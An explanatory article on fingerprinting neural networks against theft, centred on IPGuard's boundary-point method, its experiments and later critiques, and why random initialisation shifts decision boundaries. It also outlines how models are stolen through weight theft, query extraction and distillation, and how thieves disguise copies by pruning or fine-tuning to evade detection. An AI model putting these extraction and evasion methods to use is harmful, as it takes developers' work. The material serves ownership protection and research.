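# Fingerprinting neural networks against model theft: boundary-point tests and random initialisation

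## What a fingerprint test has to decide

Model fingerprinting tests whether one trained neural network was derived from another. The owner of a network finds inputs on which it gives unusual outputs, records those outputs, and later submits the same inputs to a network that may be a copy. If the two networks agree much more often than separately trained networks do, the owner has reason to suspect copying. Researchers have developed most of these methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

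Company A has sold an image classifier for a year when company B releases one with the same accuracy, and A says that B's is a copy. B replies that it trained the classifier itself, using public photographs and a published network design that A also uses. The accuracy figures can't settle the dispute. In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) trained 50 networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, and all of them labelled 91 or 92 per cent of the test images correctly. Altered copies of another network of that design scored between 88 and 92 per cent. A therefore has to find something in B's classifier that independent training would be unlikely to reproduce.

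A's network is the protected model, and B's is the suspect model. The suspect model is derived if it is a copy of A's model, altered or not, or if B trained it on the answers of A's model. It is independent if B trained it for the same task without access to A's model or its answers.

### From scores to a boundary

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network passes them through layers of arithmetic governed by a large set of internal numbers, called weights, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest logit.

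Many services also report probabilities. The usual conversion, called softmax, takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

where Zᵢ is the logit for label i. Suppose a picture gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.9 for "dog" and −2 for "lorry". The probabilities come out at about 0.55, 0.45 and 0.001, and the label is "cat", though only just. The conversion never changes the order of the labels.

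If we alter the picture a little at a time so that the logit for "cat" falls and the logit for "dog" rises, the two eventually become equal, and the label flips just beyond that point. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs x at which the two highest logits tie, meaning that Zᵢ(x) = Zⱼ(x) for two different labels i and j and no other logit is higher. The boundary divides the space of possible images into regions, each with a single label. Ordinary photographs occupy a very small part of that space, so two classifiers can agree on nearly all of them and still have different boundaries in the space between those photographs.

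Where the boundary ends up depends partly on chance. Before training, software sets the weights to random numbers, a step called random initialisation. A number called the seed fixes the random sequence, so reusing the seed gives the same starting weights. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on labelled examples. The loss has many separate low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights. Cao and colleagues derive a rule of fairness from this: if two owners train the same design on the same public data from different initialisations, their models count as different, and the fingerprint of one should not match the other. This is B's defence, and it is a hard case for any test because an honest B could share almost everything with A except the random start.

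The owner can reach the boundary with adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a trained model misclassify. The change is often too small for a person to notice. The owner might start from a photograph of a cat, calculate which pixel changes would raise the logit of another label, and apply them until the image crosses the boundary. This procedure dominates fingerprinting, according to the survey *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024). However, adversarial examples often transfer, which means that other models also misclassify an image built to make one model do so. If honest competitors' models make the same mistake, it is not evidence of copying.

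### How a model gets taken, and then disguised

The most direct way to steal a network is to take its weights. An employee can sell them to a competitor, or an outsider can reach the machine that stores them by using malware or tricking someone who has access. Some attackers use physical traces, and Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware. A thief who has all the weights also has the network's exact decision boundary.

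A thief can extract a model that is open to queries by sending it inputs, collecting its answers and training a new model on them, without breaking into any system. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) demonstrated attacks of this general kind on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. The attacks reproduced several types of model, including simple neural networks, with almost perfect agreement. The services returned confidence values with their predictions, which made extraction easier, but harmful extraction was still possible without those values.

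How much of the boundary survives extraction depends on what the thief wants. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish accuracy (doing the task well) from fidelity (matching the original's predictions on any input, including its mistakes). They argue that a thief who learns only from the original's answers cannot make a truly faithful copy, and they had to calculate weights directly to get around this limit. This is awkward for fingerprinting because a commercial thief mostly wants accuracy, and an extracted model can be accurate even if its boundary differs from the original's in the places a test examines.

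Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and most of it is legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put more than 16 million exchanges through its Claude models. In a joint advisory that September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar and broader accusations about distillation by companies based in China. These cases involve language models rather than image classifiers, but they suggest that extraction is a practical concern as well as a research topic.

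A thief will rarely deploy the stolen model untouched. Some changes have ordinary engineering motives, and others serve as a disguise:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, on the old data or on new data. The thief can adjust all the layers or only the last one, and can also reset the last layer to random values before training it again.
- Pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, or whole groups of weights called filters, and then retrains what is left to win back accuracy. It makes a model small enough for a phone.
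- Distillation also works as a disguise. A thief who already has the weights can use the stolen model to train a fresh network that contains none of them.

Heavy pruning makes a model less accurate, so Cao and colleagues stopped pruning their test copies once accuracy had fallen by more than 3 per cent. They also point out that theft is worthwhile only if stealing a model and hiding its origin takes fewer resources than training one from scratch. A fingerprint that takes a lot of resources to remove can therefore deter theft even if removal is possible.

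Owners can try to prevent theft by limiting the number of queries or monitoring for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers get around such measures. The remaining option is to detect theft afterwards, so *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats ownership verification as a separate category of defence.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

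An owner can watermark a model during training, commonly by adding a set of strange images with deliberately wrong labels to the training data. The network learns those labels along with its real task, and another model that later reproduces them is suspect. Some schemes write the watermark into the weights instead, but checking for it then requires access to the suspect model's weights.

Watermarking a model means altering it, which can make it less accurate. Cao and colleagues cite a scheme that lowered a classifier's accuracy by 0.5 per cent with only 20 planted images. The classifier worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For comparison, a much-noticed redesign of a leading network had improved accuracy on ImageNet by about 1 per cent. An owner also cannot watermark a model that is already in service without training it further.

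A fingerprint avoids both problems because the owner derives it from the finished model without changing the model. It consists of a set of test points and the protected model's outputs on them. In boundary methods, the test points are inputs close to the decision boundary. IPGuard, by Cao and colleagues, is an early example.

An owner who uses a fingerprint instead of a watermark gives up control over how rare the expected answers are. With a watermark for ten categories, the owner can draw each false label at random from the nine wrong ones. If the draw was honest, an independent model matches a given label with probability at most one in nine, whatever it outputs, and the chance that it matches all of twenty is below one in ten billion billion. With a fingerprint, the unusual answers come from training, and nobody can work out from first principles how often another training run will produce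 them too. Godinot and colleagues state that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. The only way to find out how often they occur is to try the test on many models of known origin.

### Two ways to be wrong

The owner submits the test points to the suspect model and measures the matching rate, which is the share of points where the suspect gives the same label as the protected model. If the rate reaches a threshold fixed beforehand, the owner declares that the suspect was derived from the protected model.

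Suppose A's fingerprint has 100 test points and B's classifier agrees on 60 of them. A accuses B if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. To choose between these thresholds, A has to know what derived and independent models usually score, which requires a reference pool, a collection of models whose origin is certain.

At any threshold, the test can miss a theft or accuse an innocent developer. Robustness is the share of derived models that the test flags, so low robustness means missed thefts. Uniqueness is the share of independent models that it does not flag, and one minus uniqueness is the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of models flagged, so it can improve uniqueness but also lower robustness. Good methods try to separate the matching rates of derived and independent models so widely that the choice of threshold hardly matters. *Fingerprinting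 Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) still describes achieving both robustness and uniqueness as an open question.

A missed theft harms the model's owner, while a false alarm harms an innocent developer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, consider a dispute before a judge in which either the accuser or the suspect may be dishonest. A thief will alter the model to lower its matching rate, and a dishonest accuser may choose test points that incriminate every suspect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that most published methods concentrate on the dishonest suspect. Godinot and colleagues also account for false alarms, comparing methods by the share of stolen models they catch while the false alarm rate stays under 5 per cent. Even that limit is generous to the accuser, because an owner who ran a test with a 5 per cent false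 alarm rate on 200 independent models could expect to accuse about ten innocent developers.

### What the accuser can see

A knows everything about its own model, but what it can learn about B's depends on how B has deployed it. At worst, B's service returns only a label, such as "cat" for the picture in the earlier example. Cao and colleagues designed their test for this situation so that it would work on any service that returns an answer. Some services return the few most likely labels in order, and others return the scores. Scores are much more informative near the boundary, because A can see from 0.55 and 0.45 that the picture is close to a tie, whereas a label shows only which side it fell on.

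An accuser who has both models' weights can compare the models directly. Outsiders seldom get that access, but a court may. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided an appeal between Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and Yiruike over models that turn selfies into cartoon characters. The court found the two models nearly identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). It ruled against Yiruike, which had produced no evidence of substantial differences.

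### What a match is worth in a dispute

A high matching rate is evidence that one model descends from another, but it is not a legal finding. Cao and colleagues expect the owner to follow a match by "collecting other evidence and filing a lawsuit". The match cannot show whether B had permission, and it cannot always show which model descends from the other. If A and B both fine-tuned the same freely downloadable network, their models' boundaries may be similar even though neither company used the other's model.

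Courts also consider questions that can't be settled with test points. In Beijing, Douyin won under China's unfair competition law, not under copyright. The ruling rested on Douyin's investment in its model, the market advantage it gained from the model, and Yiruike's unauthorised use. In the United States, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The law is still less clear on extraction, because the thief takes only answers that the service gave out. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation is theft or learning if copyright does not cover an AI system's outputs.

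## How IPGuard makes and uses boundary points

Company A needs inputs that its classifier and any copy will label one way and an honestly trained rival will label another. Before IPGuard, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) had used boundary points for a related purpose, watermarking a model, in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*. The owner starts from images that the model labels correctly and changes each one slightly in a direction that favours another label. Some of the changed images now get the wrong label, while others keep the right one but are closer to the boundary. The owner collects equal numbers of both and fine-tunes the model until it labels them all correctly. This shifts the boundary slightly around the mislabelled images, while the others hold it in place.

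To check a suspect model, the owner submits the same images and counts the wrong answers. Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that a model without the watermark would misclassify about half of these images because they lie so close to a boundary. Under that assumption, fewer than 42 wrong answers in 100 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the owner treats any count below 42 as a sign of the watermark.

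The coin assumption failed when the changes to the images were small. On MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, some separately trained networks without the watermark passed the test at the two smallest step sizes, because the expected answer was the correct digit and a competent network usually labels a barely altered digit correctly. At the largest step size there were no false alarms. Watermarking with a set of 100 images lowered the accuracy of one of the three test networks by 0.8 per cent on average. In another network, pruning half the weights defeated the check and left accuracy at 98.7 per cent.

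IPGuard, which Cao and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2021, leaves the model unchanged. It uses the model's own output on each test point as the expected answer, even if that output is wrong. For example, A might alter a photograph of a cat until A's classifier outputs "lorry", then record "lorry" as the expected answer. A rival classifier that still outputs "cat" does not match.

### Making one test point

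A test point should lie near the boundary but not on it. If it lies exactly on the boundary, the slightest change to the model can flip its label, so a real copy might fail to match. If it lies deep inside the region for "lorry", other good classifiers would probably output "lorry" too, so a match would be weak evidence of copying. A can't find suitable points by drawing images at random, because the boundary takes up a negligible part of the space of possible images. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the search as an optimisation problem.

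A picks a starting image that its model labels i, and a different target label j. It then changes the image x so as to make the following quantity, the objective, as small as possible:

ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(maxₜ Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the protected model's logits for the two labels, and t runs over the remaining labels. A chooses k in advance. ReLU(s) equals s when s is positive and 0 otherwise, so neither part of the sum can be negative, and the sum is zero only when both parts are.

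The part containing k, which we call the margin part, becomes zero once the logit for j exceeds the logit for i by at least k. The other part becomes zero once no remaining label scores higher than i, so it keeps i in second place. When both are zero, j leads every other label by at least k. With the margin part alone, the search could stop at an image where j was well ahead of i but some third label scored as high as j or higher.

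Suppose A sets k = 2 and starts from a cat photograph, with "lorry" as the target. The logits are 4.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "lorry" and 0.5 for "dog", the highest of the rest. The margin part is 4.0 − 1.0 + 2 = 5. The second-place part is ReLU(0.5 − 4.0) = 0, so the objective is 5.

A few steps later the logits might be 3.0 for "cat", 3.4 for "lorry" and 3.2 for "dog". The classifier now outputs "lorry", but the margin part is still 1.6. The second-place part is 0.2 because the logit for "dog" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "cat", so the objective is 1.8. The search ends when, for instance, "lorry" has 4.0, "cat" has 2.0 and no other label exceeds 2.0. The margin part is then 2.0 − 4.0 + 2 = 0, and the second-place part is also 0.

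The search uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, but here the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the pixels to lower the objective. At first this lowers the logit for "cat" and raises the one for "lorry". While the logit for "dog" is higher than the one for "cat", the "cat" logit cancels out of the objective, leaving Z(dog) − Z(lorry) + k, so the next steps lower the logit for "dog" instead. Cao and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps per point, but no search reached that limit, and most took only several steps. A needs its own model's weights for these calculations, but not B's.

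The point ends up near the boundary because the search starts on the "cat" side and stops as soon as the objective reaches zero. The objective alone would not keep the point there, because the objective is also zero for an image that scores 50 for "lorry" and 0 for every other label.

The parameter k is a gap between logits, not a distance between images. Under softmax, a gap of 2 makes "lorry" about 7.4 times as probable as "cat". A gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable, which gives "lorry" a probability close to 1, even though a small change to the image might still change the label back to "cat". IPGuard's boundary points can therefore include images that the model classifies with high confidence.

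Raising k makes altered copies more likely to give the recorded label, but it does the same for independent models, so Cao and colleagues tried a range of values to find the best compromise. On the two smaller datasets, the results improved as k rose and then got worse. On ImageNet, they had not started to get worse by k = 200. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* criticises this trial and error and calculates limits for the distance instead.

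### Choosing the start and the target

The starting image is either a random picture from the training data or pure noise, in which every pixel value is random. For a noise image, i is the label the protected model gives it. The target label is either chosen at random or the least likely label, meaning the one with the lowest logit on the starting image. Cao and colleagues tried all four combinations.

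Starting from training pictures and using the least likely label as the target gave the best results. The paper suggests that the boundary between a picture and its least likely label is more specific to the individual model. That seems plausible, since more classifiers might confuse an altered cat with a dog than with a lorry. It remains a guess because the experiments compared only the outcomes.

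A repeats the search with new starting images and targets until it has 100 test points spread over different parts of the boundary. Cao and colleagues tried sets of up to 10,000 points and found negligible improvement. A sample of 100 gives a model's matching rate to within about ten percentage points, and the differences they were looking for turned out to be several times larger.

### Checking a suspect, and scoring the check

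A submits the 100 images to B's service, resizing them if B's network takes images of a different size, and calculates the matching rate from the labels the service returns. According to Le Merrer and colleagues, Amazon's machine learning service charged ten cents for 1,000 classifications in January 2018, so 100 queries would have cost one cent.

Cao and colleagues wanted to compare ways of making test points without committing to one threshold. A standard measure for this is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 1 means that every derived model ranks above every independent model, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

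The drawback of AUC here is that it ignores how far apart the two groups are. If every derived model matched on 51 points out of 100 and every independent model on 50, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the next suspect could easily land on the wrong side. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed ARUC, the area under the robustness and uniqueness curves:

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{R(τ), U(τ)} dτ

R(τ) is the robustness when the threshold is τ, and U(τ) is the uniqueness. The formula averages the lower of the two over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In practice the authors used the 100 thresholds 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. In the example with 51 and 50 matches, only the threshold 0.51 separates the groups. At every other threshold either R or U is zero, so the ARUC is 0.01. If derived models matched on every point and independent models on none, the ARUC would be 1.

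ARUC is higher when the gap between the scores of stolen and independent models is wider, which is useful when nobody knows what the next suspect will score. However, it counts every threshold equally, including ones no careful owner would use, and gives missed thefts the same weight as false accusations. It also depends on which models are in the test.

### The experiment

Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard on photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100's pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 categories. For each dataset, they protected one residual network, a common design for image classifiers. They trained the two CIFAR models themselves and downloaded the ImageNet model already trained.

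They then made altered copies of each protected model, four by fine-tuning or retraining either the last layer or all layers, and the rest by pruning increasing amounts. For CIFAR-10, pruning produced four copies that had lost 10 to 40 per cent of their weights, and seven that had lost between one sixteenth and seven sixteenths of the filters in the pruned layers. In total, there were 15 altered copies for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet.

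IPGuard trained 80 independent models for each of the CIFAR datasets. Fifty had the same design as the protected model and differed in their random initialisation. Twenty used other network designs, ten LeNet-5 and ten VGG16, and the last ten were random forests, which classify by a vote among decision trees. For ImageNet, IPGuard used ten public networks, all with different designs from the protected model, because there was too little computing power to train new ones.

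The table gives IPGuard's results at the settings that worked best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Derived models | Lowest matching rate | Independent models | Highest matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.71 | 80 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 0.99 | 80 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, any threshold from 0.10 to 0.71 would have flagged all the copies and none of the independent models. Copies altered by fine-tuning, retraining or weight pruning still matched on all 100 points. Only filter pruning lowered the matching rate, which stayed at 1.00 until three sixteenths of the filters were gone and then fell to 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and finally 0.71. The copy with the lowest matching rate was also the least accurate, classifying 88 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the original.

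These figures also show how ARUC works. Robustness on CIFAR-10 is 1 up to a threshold of 0.71. Above that, the test misses the most heavily pruned copy, then the next, but it still flags 11 of the 15 copies at a threshold of 1.00. If no independent model had matched on any point, the ARUC would have been 0.97. The reported figure is 0.94 because the test also flags some independent models at thresholds of 0.09 and below.

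The 50 independent models of the same design matter most for B's defence. None of them matched on more than 9 of the 100 points on CIFAR-10, or on more than 2 on CIFAR-100. The random forests and LeNet-5 networks were much easier to tell apart from A's model. On CIFAR-10 the forests labelled about 40 per cent of test images correctly and the LeNet-5 networks about 65 per cent, so neither would be mistaken for A's product. The tests on ImageNet, the dataset closest to commercial use, included no retrained models of the same design, so the 0.01 result there is not evidence for or against B's defence.

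With ten categories, blind guessing would match on about 10 points in 100. The independent models of the same design all scored below that, probably because an altered cat photograph is still mostly a cat photograph. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* describes how a small change that pushes an image over one model's boundary usually leaves the predictions of independently trained models unchanged. In frontier stitching, rival models produced false matches by classifying images correctly. IPGuard avoids this by recording the wrong label, which an accurate independent model is unlikely to give.

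### Other ways to reach the boundary

A could also use a published method for making adversarial examples. Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard with three of them:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same fixed amount, up or down, in the direction that favours the target label. It takes a single step.
- The iterative version (IGSM) takes many very small steps and stops as soon as the label flips.
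- The Carlini-Wagner method searches for the smallest overall change to the image that produces the target label.

As a baseline they also took 100 random images and recorded the labels that the protected model gave them.

| Method | ARUC, CIFAR-10 | ARUC, CIFAR-100 | ARUC, ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-100 | Seconds, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
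| FGSM | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| IGSM | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 11 | 16 | 48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 20,006 | 30,645 | 121,956 |
| IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 38 | 250 | 7,634 |

The two sign methods fail in opposite ways on CIFAR-10. With FGSM, all the copies had matching rates of at least 0.74, but one independent VGG16 network scored 0.78, so no threshold could separate the groups. FGSM's single large step tends to land far from the boundary, where other models often give the same label. With IGSM, the independent models stayed at 0.03 or below, but the most heavily pruned copy scored only 0.09. IGSM stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the point so close to the boundary that a modest change to the model moves the boundary past it. The gap of 0.06 separates the groups in this experiment but would be weak evidence of theft.

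Carlini-Wagner and IPGuard are almost equal on CIFAR-10, with gaps of 0.63 and 0.62, but IPGuard is much faster. Making 100 points on CIFAR-10 took more than five and a half hours with Carlini-Wagner and 38 seconds with IPGuard, a factor of about 530. On ImageNet the times were about 34 hours and two hours, a factor of about 16.

Carlini-Wagner is slow because it searches for the least noticeable change, which a fingerprint doesn't require. IPGuard sets no limit on the change and accepts the first point that meets the condition, so its changes are somewhat larger. On CIFAR-100, the average change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, was 1.29 for IPGuard and 0.64 for Carlini-Wagner. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, these are about six and three steps per value on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

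### Limits, and how the method has fared since

Cao and colleagues state that IPGuard assumes a protected model's boundary is closer to the boundaries of its altered copies than to those of other models. They showed this for copies altered by fine-tuning, retraining and pruning. They did not test extraction because they lacked the resources, and they said a thief might evade detection through distillation. They expected an arms race between owners and thieves, and left any theoretical guarantee to future work.

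Two features of the experiment probably made the results look better than they should. The fine-tuned and retrained copies all used the original training data, which is likely to move the boundary less than new data would. The authors also chose k, and the corresponding settings of the rival methods, by picking the values that gave the best ARUC on the same models they reported scores for. In a real dispute, an owner has to fix k before seeing the suspect model.

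In *FBI* (2022), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer compared their own method with IPGuard, which they called the only earlier work on recognising altered copies that had proved practical and effective on images as large as ImageNet's.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to boundary methods. Godinot and colleagues tried a much simpler fingerprint, which uses ordinary pictures that the protected model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. This requires no gradient calculations, and on two existing benchmarks it did about as well as the best published methods. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* compared this method with IPGuard on CIFAR-10, using 120 derived and 120 independent models. The AUC was 0.723 for the shared mistakes and 0.715 for IPGuard.

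An AUC of 0.715 is far below the perfect separation of 2021. Part of the drop comes from harder disguises. IPGuard's AUC was 0.999 against pruned copies but only 0.559 against distilled ones, which is little better than chance. But the results also got worse for fine-tuned copies, which had matched on every point in the original experiment but had an AUC of only 0.741 with the new set of models. The two teams may have fine-tuned with different intensity or used different values of k. We also can't tell from the AUC whether the copies matched less often or the independent models matched more often.

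Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, found similar weaknesses on five datasets and reported that IPGuard performed worst of the methods they compared. Its ranking depended on the protected model, however. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard came last with an AUC of 0.675 when the protected model was a ResNet-18. With MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, it reached 0.821 and clearly outperformed one of the older methods. The results also vary considerably from run to run. For one kind of alteration on CIFAR-100, *LiteGuard* (2026) reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.645 to 0.839 for IPGuard's AUC.

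These three 2026 papers come from the same research group, and each proposes a competitor to IPGuard, so they don't independently confirm one another. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the competitors in *IrisFP* and *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* use a reference pool of derived and independent models to decide which test points to keep. IPGuard makes its points from the protected model alone, in about a minute for a ResNet-18.

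## Why a different random start gives a different boundary

IPGuard can tell copies from honestly retrained networks only because retraining from a new random start moves the decision boundary. The boundary moves partly because the training data have little or no effect on some combinations of weights, which stay at or near their random starting values. Training is also unstable early on, so a tiny difference between two runs can grow large.

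### Directions that the training data do not constrain

A classifier with only two weights is enough to show how a random starting value can survive training. It takes an input made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The label is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The training data are two inputs, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1.

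Training minimises the average squared difference between scores and labels. The score is w₁ on the first input and −w₁ on the second, so both inputs contribute the same squared error and the loss is

L = (w₁ − 1)²

Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss. For w₁ the slope is 2(w₁ − 1), so w₁ moves towards 1 from either side. With a learning rate of 0.1 (the number that scales each step), every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The other weight, w₂, does not appear in the loss, because in the training data it always multiplies a zero. Its slope is therefore zero, and it keeps its random starting value however long the training lasts.

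Suppose w₂ starts at 0.8 in company A's classifier and at −0.9 in company B's. Both classifiers end with w₁ = 1 and label both training inputs correctly. They also agree on every other input with x₂ = 0, so they get the same score on any accuracy test that uses only such inputs. But A's boundary is the line x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0 and B's is x₁ − 0.9x₂ = 0. The two lines lean in opposite directions and meet only at the origin.

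Starting from (1, 0) and lowering x₂ brings A's score to zero at x₂ = −1.25, so the test point (1, −1.4) lies just beyond A's boundary. The table shows how four classifiers label this point.

| Classifier | w₂ before training | w₂ after training | Score at (1, −1.4) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.12 | −1 |
| Copy of A's, fine-tuned on the same data | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.12 | −1 |
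| B's, trained on the same data | −0.9 | −0.9 | 2.26 | +1 |
| New model, trained on A's answers to the training inputs | −0.9 | −0.9 | 2.26 | +1 |

The fine-tuned copy matches because the thief took the 0.8 with the other weights, and more training on the same inputs does not change it. The new model in the last row learned from A but does not match, because A's scores on the two training inputs are 1 and −1, the same as the original labels, and contain no information about w₂. A thief who also submitted (0, 1) and received the score 0.8 could have learned w₂.

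New training data can destroy the fingerprint. If we add the input (1, 0.5) with the label +1, the only weights that fit all three inputs are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches these weights from any start, so A's copy and B's classifier would end up with the same boundary.

A match on this single point would be weak evidence, because a new classifier gives A's label at (1, −1.4) whenever its w₂ starts above about 0.714. If starting values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that happens in 24 per cent of runs. More test points would add little here, because they would all depend on the same random number. An image classifier has thousands of input dimensions and far more weights, so its test points can depend on many random numbers.

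### How far the example carries over to real networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple kind of neural network. Its output is

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Each hidden neuron i computes a weighted sum of the input numbers, using its own list of weights wᵢ, and passes the result on if it is positive. The sign of N(x) gives the label. Melamed and colleagues assume that all training inputs lie in a flat subspace, just as the two inputs above lie on the horizontal axis. Every update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in that subspace too. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value.

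These untrained parts affect the output only for inputs outside the subspace, but the effect is large even just outside it. Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of directions perpendicular to the data, m the number of hidden neurons and k the number that are active on a given input. With high probability, the slope of the output in the perpendicular directions is at least √(kℓ/(2md)). If half the neurons are active and half the directions are perpendicular to the data, this lower bound is about 0.35 per unit of change in the input.

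Melamed and colleagues also construct a single direction that takes inputs in the subspace across the boundary, forwards for one label and backwards for the other. They build it entirely from the untrained parts of the weights, adding those of neurons with negative uᵢ and subtracting those of neurons with positive uᵢ. They wanted to explain adversarial examples and did not compare networks. But a different random start gives different untrained parts and therefore a different direction, and a fingerprint depends on such differences.

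The proof covers only networks with two labels in which only the first layer is trained. The result about crossing the boundary also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, this allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique. The result that the perpendicular weights do not change during training does not need it.

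Real pictures lie fairly close to a flat subspace, but not exactly in one. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90 per cent of the variation between pictures, and 216 account for 95 per cent. The remaining directions still contain some variation, so training also changes the weights along them, presumably more slowly.

Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also reduces the starting values. After T steps with learning rate η and decay λ, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of an untrained part of the weights is left. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and 25,000 steps, 29 per cent is left. If a thief fine-tuned A's two-weight classifier with these settings, w₂ would shrink from 0.8 to about 0.23. The score at (1, −1.4) would become positive, so the copy would no longer match A at that point.

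Melamed and colleagues found signs of the same effect in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. When they made the random starting weights of the first layer smaller, an input had to move farther in directions outside the data's subspace to cross the boundary. The distance to the boundary within the subspace hardly changed. They left open what happens when the data lie on a curved surface, or when the network is convolutional, like the residual networks that IPGuard protected.

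In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) give an informal version of the argument for ordinary image classifiers. They point out that data become sparser as the number of input dimensions grows. In regions with few training examples, the signal that would change the weights is weak, so training is unlikely to replace their random starting values. They conclude that chance alone determines where the boundary runs in those regions.

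The researchers took points very close to one network's boundary and submitted them to 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights. On average, 2 per cent of these networks gave the same wrong label on MNIST, and 23 per cent did on CIFAR-10, so the random start clearly matters near the boundary. The experiments can't show that sparse data are the reason, however, because unstable training could produce the same result.

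### Small differences that grow

In the two-weight classifier, a difference between two starts persists but never grows. If B's w₂ had started at 0.8000001, it would have stayed there, and B's boundary would have been almost identical to A's. In networks with hidden layers, a small difference can grow during training.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount possible for a 32-bit number, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The difference was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three.

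Both networks reached about 90 per cent accuracy, but such networks do not make the same mistakes. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many one-bit changes, pairs of trained networks disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 10.7 per cent for networks with entirely different starting weights. Linear models gave the same test labels after a one-bit change, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

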